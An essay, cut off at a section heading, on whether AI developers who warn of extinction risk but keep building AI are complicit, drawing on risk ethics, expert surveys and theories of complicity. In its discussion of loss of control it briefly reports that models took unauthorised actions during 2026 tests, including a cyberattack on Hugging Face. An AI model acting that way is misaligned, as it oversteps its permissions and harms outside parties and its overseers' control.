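# The moral responsibility of AI developers: complicity, professional duty and what signing a statement can discharge

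## Who AI developers are, and the argument that they share responsibility for AI's risks

An AI developer is a person whose work helps build advanced AI systems, whether as a researcher, an engineer or an executive who directs that work. Many AI developers believe, and say publicly, that the technology could kill or disempower all of humanity, yet they continue to build it. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked when a person who takes part in a dangerous enterprise shares responsibility for what it does. AI development is an unusual case because the participants are often the ones warning of the danger.

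Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research into how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for solving this problem in systems far more intelligent than humans. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan,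 2026), Marks said that development continues because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Some critics think AI developers' warnings about AI are marketing. VandeHei and Allen talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened. If the critics were right, the developers would be guilty of a fairly ordinary kind of deceit. The moral question is harder if the developers mean what they say.

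### The companies, the work and the risks

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Most of their jobs have little to do with making AI safe. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, judges in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the overwhelming majority of roles speed up progress towards more powerful systems. Researchers and engineers do this directly, while people in sales, fundraising or recruitment do it by making the company more successful.

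Capabilities work mainly has the effect of making AI systems more powerful, for example by training larger models, improving their architecture or finding better data. Safety work mainly aims to make them less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment research, testing for dangerous abilities, and guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Because the first is defined by its effect and the second by its aim, a single project can be both. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its further training. It has helped developers control their models, but it has arguably also sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want is more useful and attracts more users. A researcher can therefore sincerely do safety work that, on balance, increases the risk.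 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still lowers the risk on net, but concedes that experts disagree sharply about which research does.

Some critics draw the moral line between capabilities work and alignment work. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Samin tells readers not to do capabilities work for Anthropic, arguing that the company's part in the AI race makes everyone's death earlier and more likely. Samin has no strong view on alignment work there.

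The risk that Hubinger and Coxon have in mind is mainly loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody gave it and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. There are small precedents. During internal tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Misuse is a separate danger that needs no failure of the system, as when a model gives someone the help they ask for with a biological weapon or malware. Other harms are already occurring, including discriminatory outputs, breaches of privacy and fraud with faked voices and images. A developer's responsibility could differ across these harms, since in cases of misuse, for instance, the person who asks is also a wrongdoer.

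Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, a figure Nanda calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave 5% for extinction or something similarly bad. Participants in a large forecasting tournament gave roughly 3% for extinction by the end of the century.

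### Four senses of responsibility

People who disagree about whether developers are "responsible" for these risks may be using the word in different senses. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, distinguishes several senses using the example of a party guest who knocks over an expensive vase.

The guest's movement is part of the explanation of why the vase broke, so the guest is causally responsible. That much carries no criticism; the weather can be responsible for a humid summer in the same sense. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Suppose the host had hired someone to look after the valuables for the evening. Keeping the vase out of the way was then that person's job, whoever knocked it over. Blameworthiness is what the host has in mind on coming back from the kitchen and asking angrily who is responsible. If the guest bumped the vase out of malice,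 or was not looking, then resentment is in order. And there is still broken china on the floor. Someone ought to sweep it up before anybody steps on it, and someone ought to pay. This last, forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent further harm or repair what has happened, and the guest may well have it even if the whole thing was an accident. (Tognazzini also counts legal responsibility, which a court assigns.)

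An engineer who makes a company's training runs more efficient is causally responsible for a little of whatever the resulting models do. Her contract gives her duties to her employer, and her profession may give her duties to the public. None of this determines whether she is to blame for anything. Even if she is blameless, she could have a strong duty to help prevent a disaster, simply because she is one of the few people who understand the system.

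A developer can be to blame today for exposing other people to the risk of a disaster, though nobody can yet be to blame for the disaster itself, because it has not happened. Similarly, a driver who speeds through a village is at fault even if the street turns out to be empty.

### Knowledge and control

Blame has two standard conditions, control and knowledge. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, illustrates both with a visitor who breaks his vase. If a child runs down the hall and knocks the visitor into the vase, the visitor lacks control. If somebody has just put the vase behind a door, and the visitor opens the door with no reason to suspect it is there, the visitor lacks knowledge. In both cases the visitor helps to cause the damage but is not to blame.

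A developer who has said publicly that AI may kill everyone can hardly plead ignorance, because the warning is evidence that they knew of the danger. Philosophers disagree about what a person must know or be able to foresee to be morally responsible, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* surveys the rival theories. This disagreement matters more for a developer who has never thought about the danger than for one who has estimated its probability.

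Control is harder to establish, because an engineer controls what she works on but hardly ever whether her company trains the next model. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to say who was responsible for what, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and a weak response to the first accident reports all played a part. The investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person. That doesn't mean nobody was at fault, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

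Developers also lack full control over the models. Marks says that researchers have no reliable way to align them, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. Another of Duff's examples suggests that this lack of control does not excuse developers. A driver whose steering fails without warning is not to blame for hitting a parked car, but one who neglected to have the car checked is to blame, even though he also couldn't steer at the moment of the crash. A developer who helps to build a system knowing that nobody can reliably steer it looks more like the negligent driver, and in one respect worse, because the developer knew of the fault beforehand.

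Duff also uses the damaged car to distinguish being answerable for something from being liable to blame for it. The car's owner may demand an explanation from whoever drove into it, and a good explanation averts blame. The driver might offer a justification, such as that swerving was the only way to avoid running over a small boy, or an excuse, such as that the steering of a well-maintained car suddenly failed. Swerving to avoid a snail would not be an adequate justification. Without an adequate explanation, the presumption of blame stands. By the same reasoning, if a critic shows that an AI developer knowingly helped to create a serious danger, the developer must answer for it, but is liable to blame only if the answer is inadequate.

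### From companies to persons

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whom experts hold responsible. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and may revise their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who began the study, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, each rating only those in areas they knew.

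The experts estimated, on average, a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a threshold far below extinction. They also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing AI's risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public affected by AI, who were among the most vulnerable to it, mostly received 2 or 3.

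Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation to act, capability to act and causal influence on the harm, and asked for a single score covering all three. The ratings therefore cover causal and forward-looking responsibility, but not blameworthiness. The panel may also have been unusually worried, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk tend to take the subject seriously. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, meaning that more data would not resolve it.

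A larger gap for the present question is that the survey defines a "developer" as an entity that creates general-purpose models, in practice a company or other organisation. A company can be at fault when a given employee is not. Nobody blames an airline's caterers for a neglected engine, for example. But it is also a mistake to assign all of the fault to the company and none to the people who work there. Saeri and colleagues warn of a similar problem among organisations, where many can share responsibility and none end up holding it. Executives who decide what to train and when to release it are closely connected to the company's conduct, while an engineer's connection depends on what she contributes and what she knows at the time.

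### The argument

The case against developers who warn of the danger and carry on tries to supply that link. It has five premises:

1. Building frontier AI in the way companies now build it wrongfully endangers other people.
2. Whoever knowingly contributes to a wrongful enterprise shares responsibility for it.
3. This holds even if the contribution is tiny, or if someone else would have made it.
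4. It fails only if the contribution is justified.
5. Signing a statement neither ends the contribution nor justifies it.

A developer who signs a statement but keeps building AI therefore remains complicit, meaning that they share responsibility for a wrong that a group commits. A statement here is a public text that asserts a belief or asks others to act, without binding the signer. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed one calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development.

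As worded, the conclusion goes further than the premises, which show only that a signature is not a justification. A developer may have some other justification. The conclusion follows only for developers without one, and much of the dispute is about how many have one. The argument also leaves open how much blame a complicit person deserves, which could be very little.

Each premise has opponents. People who think the danger is remote or the benefits are larger deny that building frontier AI wrongs anyone (1). One well-known doubter of the danger is Yann LeCun, whom 80,000 Hours describes as a vocal sceptic of AI safety. Some philosophers deny that knowingly contributing is enough for shared responsibility (2). They think a person must also intend to do their part in what the group is doing. People who measure responsibility by the difference an act makes reject the claim about tiny or replaceable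 contributions (3). 80,000 Hours has heard this objection from people considering jobs at AI companies and is unpersuaded, partly because a company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do better work than the next candidate.

Defenders of working at AI companies mostly accept that a contribution needs a justification (4) and say that they have one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, thought that working there might be the best way to make AI safer. Others criticize (4) because they think no good a person hopes to do can justify speeding up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. A signer can reply to the point about signing (5) that no company will slow down alone, that a collective slowdown needs pressure from people whom governments believe, and that signing is therefore part of what justifies staying.

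## Wrongful risk: when endangering others is wrong, and how much blame it earns

Premise 1 is that building frontier AI wrongfully endangers other people. The word "wrongfully" matters because people endanger one another all the time, usually without doing anything wrong.

### Why some risks are permissible

Driving slightly endangers pedestrians, and flying a plane over houses slightly endangers the people below. Both would therefore violate a right not to have one's life put at risk, though such a right seems a natural extension of the right not to be killed. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, and Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff discuss it in their 2012 survey of the ethics of risk. The opposite view, that a risk wrongs nobody unless harm results, is no better, because it would allow someone to play Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger as long as the chamber turned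 out to be empty.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), the blogger Nicholas Decker uses the problem of paralysis against people who oppose AI on moral grounds. Driving to work may kill somebody, and talking to a person may give them the flu, so he argues that an act can't be wrong merely because it risks other people's deaths. He adds that anyone who then argues about which numbers to believe has already accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right.

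Decker's first point is correct, but the second doesn't follow. A drunk driver with ten miles to go will very probably get home without hurting anyone, and a sober commuter imposes a larger risk over a year of driving. Yet only the drunk driver acts wrongly, because he or she could have taken a taxi. A non-consequentialist can give weight to probabilities and also to whether the person took care, who agreed to the risk and who benefits.

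Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly 0.15% of the world's population over a decade. Evan Hubinger's figure for AI over the same period, more than 10%, is about seventy times as high.

### How likely is the danger?

People who cite a survey on this question often cite the one from 2022, which had 738 respondents. AI Impacts repeated it in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers, and this larger survey is a better guide. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined the answers of the 1,321 who gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so it makes little sense to speak of "the" expert estimate. Depending on the wording of the question, Grace, Stewart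 and colleagues (2024), who ran the survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. (Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median was 10%, but they were probably echoing what people have written.)

Some researchers distrust the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scholarly association, declined to take part because of its "AI-doomer" framing. If many others with similar views also declined, the results would be too gloomy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods replies that the invitation to about 20,000 researchers didn't mention risk, and that 15% responded, a normal rate for a survey of this size. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave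 a median of 5%.

This last finding is good evidence that the result didn't come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. It also makes it more likely that respondents were echoing others, since 5% may be what people say when asked about a disaster they have hardly considered. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

A University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 researchers seems to point the other way. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concludes that they are not. AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey for its response rate of only 4%. The two results may be compatible anyway, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about something else. Having that other worry would hardly make the researcher less open to moral criticism.

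In 2023, AI researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In a newer survey, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (described in Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

Other sceptics object to giving percentages at all. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He thinks the industry has exploited old tales about intelligent machines and the myth of geniuses whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that journalists then assume the people who make the technology know best.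 Ball suspects that these people have come to believe the myth themselves, and he doesn't accuse them of lying.

Ball is right that skill at training AI models doesn't make anyone good at forecasting the end of the world, but a claim with a suspicious origin can still be true. As Ball notes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was warning about superintelligence in 2014, before today's companies had anything to sell, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. The lack of data also counts against confident claims of safety, just as a lack of data on whether a new kind of reactor would melt down would be no reason to think it safe.

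### Would the benefits outweigh the risk?

The simplest test of whether a risk is permissible compares its likely benefits with its likely harms. Advanced AI might cure diseases and make everyone much richer, and people will die while they wait for the cures. Decker makes an extreme version of this argument, claiming that everyone alive today is going to die and that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) is the only plausible way to prevent it. On this view, extinction would only change the timing of deaths that were coming anyway.

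A rough calculation shows why this argument is worth taking seriously. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live, and AI either kills everyone at once, with probability p, or gives each person B extra years. The gamble lengthens the average person's expected life if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × 40. At a 5% risk, B only has to exceed about two years. At 10%, it has to exceed about four and a half years, and cures for cancer and heart disease might well add that much.

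However, this compares building AI now with never building it, and many critics would accept building it later. Suppose, very generously, that AI would end all death on the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive, so a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A developer who puts that chance at 10% would have reason to wait if they believed an extra year of safety work would remove about a thirteenth of it.

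The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* offers some evidence that slower progress would reduce the risk. Its experts' forecasts imply that AI is five times as likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. But AI is also much more powerful in the rapid scenario, so a deliberate slowdown might remove only part of the difference in risk.

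The calculation also leaves out everyone who isn't yet born. Derek Parfit argued that a disaster that kills 100% of humanity is far worse than one that kills 99%, because it also prevents all the generations that would have followed. On this view, even a small reduction in the risk far outweighs the harm of a few years' delay. Decker disagrees, thinking that people who never exist lose nothing.

Counting future beings can also favour taking the risk if some of them are AIs. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that people at AI companies who want to maximise total wellbeing might accept a risk of human extinction for the chance of a universe full of blissful AIs. The essay offers little evidence that they would. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, and it relies partly on the researcher Andrew Critch's guess that about 10% of AI professionals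 are comfortable with morally superior AIs replacing humans. But it identifies a real problem with the test. The answer depends on whose welfare counts, and developers currently decide that for everyone else.

### Consent, fairness and precaution

A surgeon may perform an operation with a 5% risk of death on a patient who agrees to it, but not on one who refuses, even if the likely benefit outweighs the risk. Nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the risk from AI. Decker believes that everyone now alive would take some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Maybe many would, but a surgeon can't operate on someone without their consent because most patients would have agreed.

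Polls suggest that people want AI on different terms from the current ones. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans also want it kept under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These findings cover only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people at risk.

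Defenders of the companies can reply that no large technology could go ahead if everyone had to consent to it, and that cars were introduced without a vote. Elected governments make these decisions on people's behalf instead, and they have so far let the companies carry on. This reply is reasonable but weaker for a new technology, which a government may permit only because it hasn't yet decided what to do about it.

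The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that risks take away people's safe options, which may explain why the lack of consent matters even if no harm ever comes. If somebody buries landmines in a meadow, a walker who crosses it unhurt has still lost the chance of a safe walk. Similarly, a person who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous can refuse to use it, but can't move somewhere it wouldn't affect them.

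The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This allows ordinary risks such as driving, which more or less meets the condition because pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and probably ride in cars too.

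AI does better on this test than one might expect. A cure for malaria would help people who have never heard of Anthropic, and AI developers would also die in the catastrophe they fear, unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke. But a drunk driver also risks their own life, which doesn't make it all right to risk anyone else's. The largest financial gains go to staff and investors, while a subsistence farmer bears the same risk of death and may see little of the money. Older people also need a smaller gain to offset the risk. In the calculation above, at a 10% risk, a person with five years left comes out ahead if AI adds seven months to their life, whereas a child with 75 years left needs more than eight extra years.

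Even a risk that is fair and worth taking has to be made reasonably small. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this, under which a person is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. With eight billion lives at stake, a precaution that lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation, so its burden would have to be extremely large before skipping it was reasonable.

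Regulators often set a maximum acceptable risk as well. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that an industry should expose members of the public to no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Hubinger's estimate works out at about 1 in 100. MIT Sloan similarly compares the results of the survey by Saeri and colleagues with the usual limits, and concludes that the catastrophic risks far exceed them.

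The companies take precautions, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities, and no technology is perfectly safe. But some of their researchers admit that they can't reliably align what they build. An engineer who admitted that she couldn't reliably make a bridge safe would be expected to keep it closed. Unless the companies can justify going ahead by pointing to less careful rivals, premise 1 seems hard to reject for anyone who puts the risk at even 1%, though it is much less convincing for someone who puts it at one in a million.

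### How much blame?

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, ranks wrongdoers by their state of mind. The worst offenders cause harm on purpose, and the next worst know that harm is practically certain. Reckless people, who rank third, consciously take a substantial and unjustified risk. Negligent people, who rank last, don't notice a risk they should have noticed.

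Hardly any AI developers want to kill everyone. AI Frontiers quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that human extinction would be OK if humans were holding the universe back, but accepting an outcome is different from aiming at it. Few developers think extinction is practically certain, either. A developer who puts the chance at 10% and keeps building is reckless if the risk is unjustified. The estimate alone doesn't make the developer reckless, since a surgeon may knowingly take a 10% risk for a good reason.

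An engineer who has never thought about the danger is at most negligent. Awkwardly, this makes the developers who have thought hardest about the danger, and been most honest about it, seem more to blame than colleagues who never considered it. This problem is partly resolved by the fact that some ignorance is deliberate. Suppose an engineer suspects that the model she is training has failed a safety test, and avoids the meeting where she would find out. Courts often treat such wilful ignorance as knowledge, and it would be odd if missing the meeting excused her. But a colleague who honestly never wondered about the danger isn't wilfully ignorant, and I can't avoid the conclusion that this person is less to blame.

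Even if Ball is right that the danger is a myth, that does not by itself excuse developers who believe in it. Someone who points an unloaded gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing it is loaded, puts nobody in danger, but we would still think very badly of them because of what they were willing to do.

### If no catastrophe comes

In 1976 Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams published a pair of papers on what Williams called moral luck. One of Nagel's examples is a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself terribly for the death, but if no child appears, he has only a minor lapse to regret. He was equally careless in both cases, and he had no control over the child. So either people are to blame for things outside their control, or we are wrong to judge the two cases so differently.

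Michael Zimmerman's attractive solution is that the unlucky driver is to blame for more things than the lucky one, but isn't more blameworthy. On this view, AI developers who take an unjustified risk are equally blameworthy whether or not it leads to harm. People who think that outcomes do affect the degree of blame can say that the developers are lucky to deserve less blame if everything turns out well, but this doesn't imply that they did nothing wrong.

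There is also a practical reason to judge AI developers before the outcome is known. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to blame them. If it doesn't, survival will be very weak evidence about how large the risk was, because humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving if the risk was 10% and a 99.9% chance if it was 0.1%. Survivors will still be tempted to conclude that the risk was always tiny.

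Williams discusses a painter, loosely modelled on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art in Tahiti. Williams thinks only success could justify the choice to the painter himself, who can't know in advance whether he will succeed. Some AI developers may be hoping that the cures will arrive and justify their gamble in a similar way. But Williams thinks the painter's family might still have grounds for complaint even if the paintings were great. Similarly, people who survived a risk they never accepted could be glad of the cures and still resent the gamble.

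### Excuses

Some developers sincerely think the risk is negligible, so they aren't consciously taking a serious risk and can't be reckless. But their sincerity may not excuse them. In an 1877 essay, the mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is safe, but he convinces himself that it is, lets it sail, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held that the shipowner was guilty of the emigrants' deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had, and that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

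A developer with a large salary has the same sort of motive as the shipowner to believe that the work is safe. That doesn't show the belief is wrong, and someone who has read the arguments for catastrophe carefully and found them weak has a good excuse. But the disagreement among researchers should limit the developer's confidence. Suppose a developer thinks the risk is practically zero, but allows a one-in-ten chance that the colleagues who say 5% are right. The developer's own estimate then has to be at least 0.5%, which means 40 million expected deaths.

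Junior staff have less control than executives and usually know less, so they are normally less to blame. They can often say that they trusted their superiors, but that excuse is harder to make at a company where senior researchers say publicly that the product might kill everyone. Junior staff can also resign, as Jacob Coxon, whom Ball describes as a junior researcher, did at 27.

Needing the money is a weak excuse for most staff at frontier AI companies, who are well paid and could find other work. Duress normally involves a threat that a reasonably firm person couldn't be expected to resist, and a smaller salary hardly meets that standard. Workers on American H-1B visas are in a different position, because if they lose their jobs they generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. For someone who has children in school, or who would be in danger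 in their home country, this is a serious reason not to resign immediately. It is less convincing if they have had several years to look for a sponsor outside frontier AI. It also excuses only staying in the job, not volunteering for the company's most dangerous project.

### Should people who work at AI companies be stigmatised?

People argued at length about this question in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had written a post urging people to have the courage to say plainly how dangerous AI is. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that people should also have the courage to condemn those who build it, including those who do safety work at AI companies. Miller wanted to call them evil and ostracise them, then offer them redemption if they left and blew the whistle.

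Miller argued that warnings without condemnation sound insincere, because you wouldn't stay on friendly terms with someone who was threatening your children. He also thought stigma works, as when campaigners made slavery shameful and later did the same for chemical weapons and landmines. He thought laws alone would fail because police and soldiers enforce a ban reliably only if they believe it is right.

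Several people objected that calling someone evil makes it harder for that person to change their mind gradually and easier for them to stop listening. They preferred to condemn the work. One of them thought the United Nations might reasonably prosecute nearly everyone at the big AI companies, but still wouldn't call them evil, because people who do terrible things in one setting may behave decently in most others. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, reacted much as the objectors predicted. After others brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, Barak called the comparison abhorrent and said it gave no motivation to engage with people who made it.

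Another commenter compared Miller's strategy with that of militant vegans, who call meat-eaters murderers and mostly get ignored. Somebody answered that nearly everyone eats meat and so feels accused, whereas very few people build frontier AI. Another reply was that campaigns against dangerous technologies have usually targeted companies and politicians, so nobody really knows what would happen if one targeted researchers.

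The objectors have the stronger argument about the word "evil". Recklessness is a fault in how someone acts, and an otherwise kind and conscientious person can be reckless. It is harder to say whether stigma would slow the industry. Miller's historical examples all involved laws or treaties as well as shame, so it is difficult to tell how much the shame contributed, and Barak is only one person. Stigma might also affect people differently. Someone who has spent five years at OpenAI has a career to defend and may well resist the pressure, but a graduate with three job offers can avoid the disapproval by accepting one of the other offers.

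## Complicity: sharing in a wrong that others commit

Premise 2 is that whoever knowingly contributes to a wrongful enterprise shares responsibility for it. A bus driver who takes a burglar across town contributes to the burglary, but hardly anyone would blame the driver. Philosophers mostly agree that a friend who lends the burglar a crowbar, knowing what it is for, is complicit. They disagree about why, and their reasons lead to different conclusions about people who work on AI.

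### What complicity is, and what it isn't

Lepora and Goodin, in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), define complicity as contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. That wrong is the principal wrong, and whoever commits it is the principal.

Being complicit in a wrong falls short of committing it jointly with others. If three people rob a bank, one holding the gun, one keeping watch and one driving the getaway car, Lepora and Goodin call all three co-principals and hold each fully responsible for the robbery. Similarly, executives who decide together to train a model that wrongfully endangers people are co-principals, not one another's accomplices.

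Benefiting from a wrong is also different from contributing to it. *Complicity and Causality*, by the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), mentions multinational companies that profit from roads and ports a country has built with slave labour. They may be acting wrongly, but the slavery came first and they didn't help to bring it about. Similarly, someone who takes a drug that a frontier model helped to discover benefits without contributing, but a subscriber whose fees pay for the next model is contributing.

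People who fail to prevent a wrong are harder to classify. Gardner gives the example of a parent who kills a toddler by going away for a month and leaving her locked in without food. A parent who instead fails to stop somebody else from poisoning her isn't the killer but may well be an accomplice. Gardner thinks failing to prevent a wrong often isn't enough for complicity, because most of us are much better at preventing our own wrongs than other people's. On this reasoning, a head of safety who could halt a dangerous launch but lets it go ahead may be complicit, while a member of the public who never wrote to a politician about AI probably isn't.

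Mere association with a wrongdoer isn't complicity. In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) argues that an accomplice must do something that contributes to the wrong, and he distinguishes complicity from being tainted by another person's wrong. Being married to an AI developer, for example, contributes nothing to AI development. But association can become a contribution if it encourages the wrongdoer, as when a gang commits another crime because it knows the neighbours won't report it.

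### Kutz: taking part on purpose

Christopher Kutz, who teaches law and philosophy at Berkeley, thinks people become accountable for what a group does by intentionally taking part in it. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), he starts from the fact that groups do most of the serious harm in modern life, but their individual members rarely make a difference to it. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, nobody would be accountable for that harm.

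His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. As Peter Levine retells it in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 1,000 planes with 8,000 crewmen started a firestorm that killed about 35,000 civilians and did nothing to bring victory closer. (The real toll was probably lower, and Surf Wiki's *Bombing of Dresden* puts it at up to 25,000.) Just as many people would have died if 999 planes had flown, so any crewman could truthfully tell a survivor that he would have saved nobody by staying at home. But all 8,000 could say the same, which would mean that nobody was accountable for burning down the city.

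Kutz avoids this result with his Complicity Principle. A crewman is accountable because he intentionally took part in the wrong the others did (the basis of his accountability), and he is accountable for everything they did together, however little his own bombs added (the object).

Taking part requires a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, explains this with Kutz's example of a picnic for which one person buys the cheese and another the wine. Each is the sole author of one purchase, but each is also an author of the picnic. A crewman who flies his plane as his share of the raid is likewise an author of the raid, even if he hates the idea of killing civilians and would be glad to miss.

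In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz calls intentional participation a threshold. Anyone who participates intentionally is accountable, but how depends on their position and on who is asking. He doesn't claim that each crewman committed 35,000 murders. Levine thinks nobody should accuse the crewmen of homicide, but that, unlike someone who was at home in Iowa that night, they owe regret, remembrance and perhaps active support for peace with Germany.

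The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that, on a strong reading, Kutz's principle would let us blame any crewman for the destruction of Dresden. Lawson replies that responsibility comes in degrees, depending on how far people's jobs force them to treat the group's goal as their own. He borrows Kutz's example of an imaginary company that sells land mines to poor countries. The vice-president for sales has to persuade customers that the mines are reliable and destructive. An engineer has to make the control modules work but can avoid thinking about where they go, and a shipping clerk only has to get the packages out in good order. All three are accountable, the vice-president most and the clerk least.

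Employees often describe their jobs narrowly to avoid this conclusion. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, discusses another of Kutz's characters, Miriam, a pacifist whose university laboratory is funded by the US Defense Department. Her research will probably be used in weapons, but Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she can't sincerely think of the two as separate. Pauer-Studer thinks he underestimates how good people are at deceiving themselves. Her own test is whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given what the organisation is for and what counts there as doing the job well, regardless of what Miriam can bring herself to believe.

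### Gardner: contributing through somebody else

Gardner holds that an accomplice always makes a causal contribution through what the principal does. If I pay a hitman to kill my enemy, the hitman is the killer, but I also cause the death. His free choice to take the job doesn't break the causal chain between my payment and the death. He is no less responsible for the killing because I paid him, and I am responsible for getting him to do it.

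Someone can be an accomplice even if the wrong would have happened without their help. If a burglar uses a borrowed crowbar, the lender has contributed to the burglary, even if the burglar could easily have kicked the door in. But Gardner insists that the help must have had some effect. Help that had no effect is only attempted complicity, which may still be wrong, just as attempted murder is.

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that this leaves out too many people. He argues that someone who supplies a spare crowbar that never leaves the bag is also an accomplice, because it might have been useful. His more serious case is that of the American government lawyers who, after the attacks of September 2001, wrote memoranda that gave legal cover for torturing prisoners. Officials would probably have gone ahead without the memoranda, and some of the interrogations may have taken place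 before the lawyers wrote them. Kutz still thinks the torture morally taints the lawyers, and he uses their case to argue that someone can be an accomplice without having caused anything.

Suppose an engineer spends a year on a new training method with her team, and her company drops it before the final run. Kutz would hold her accountable for the finished model because she did her part in building it. Gardner would say that she tried to contribute and failed. Kutz's answer seems better here, though Gardner's would seem better if the idea had come from an outsider who emailed it in. This suggests that participation matters even when it has no effect, but only for members of the group.

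### Lepora and Goodin: four factors

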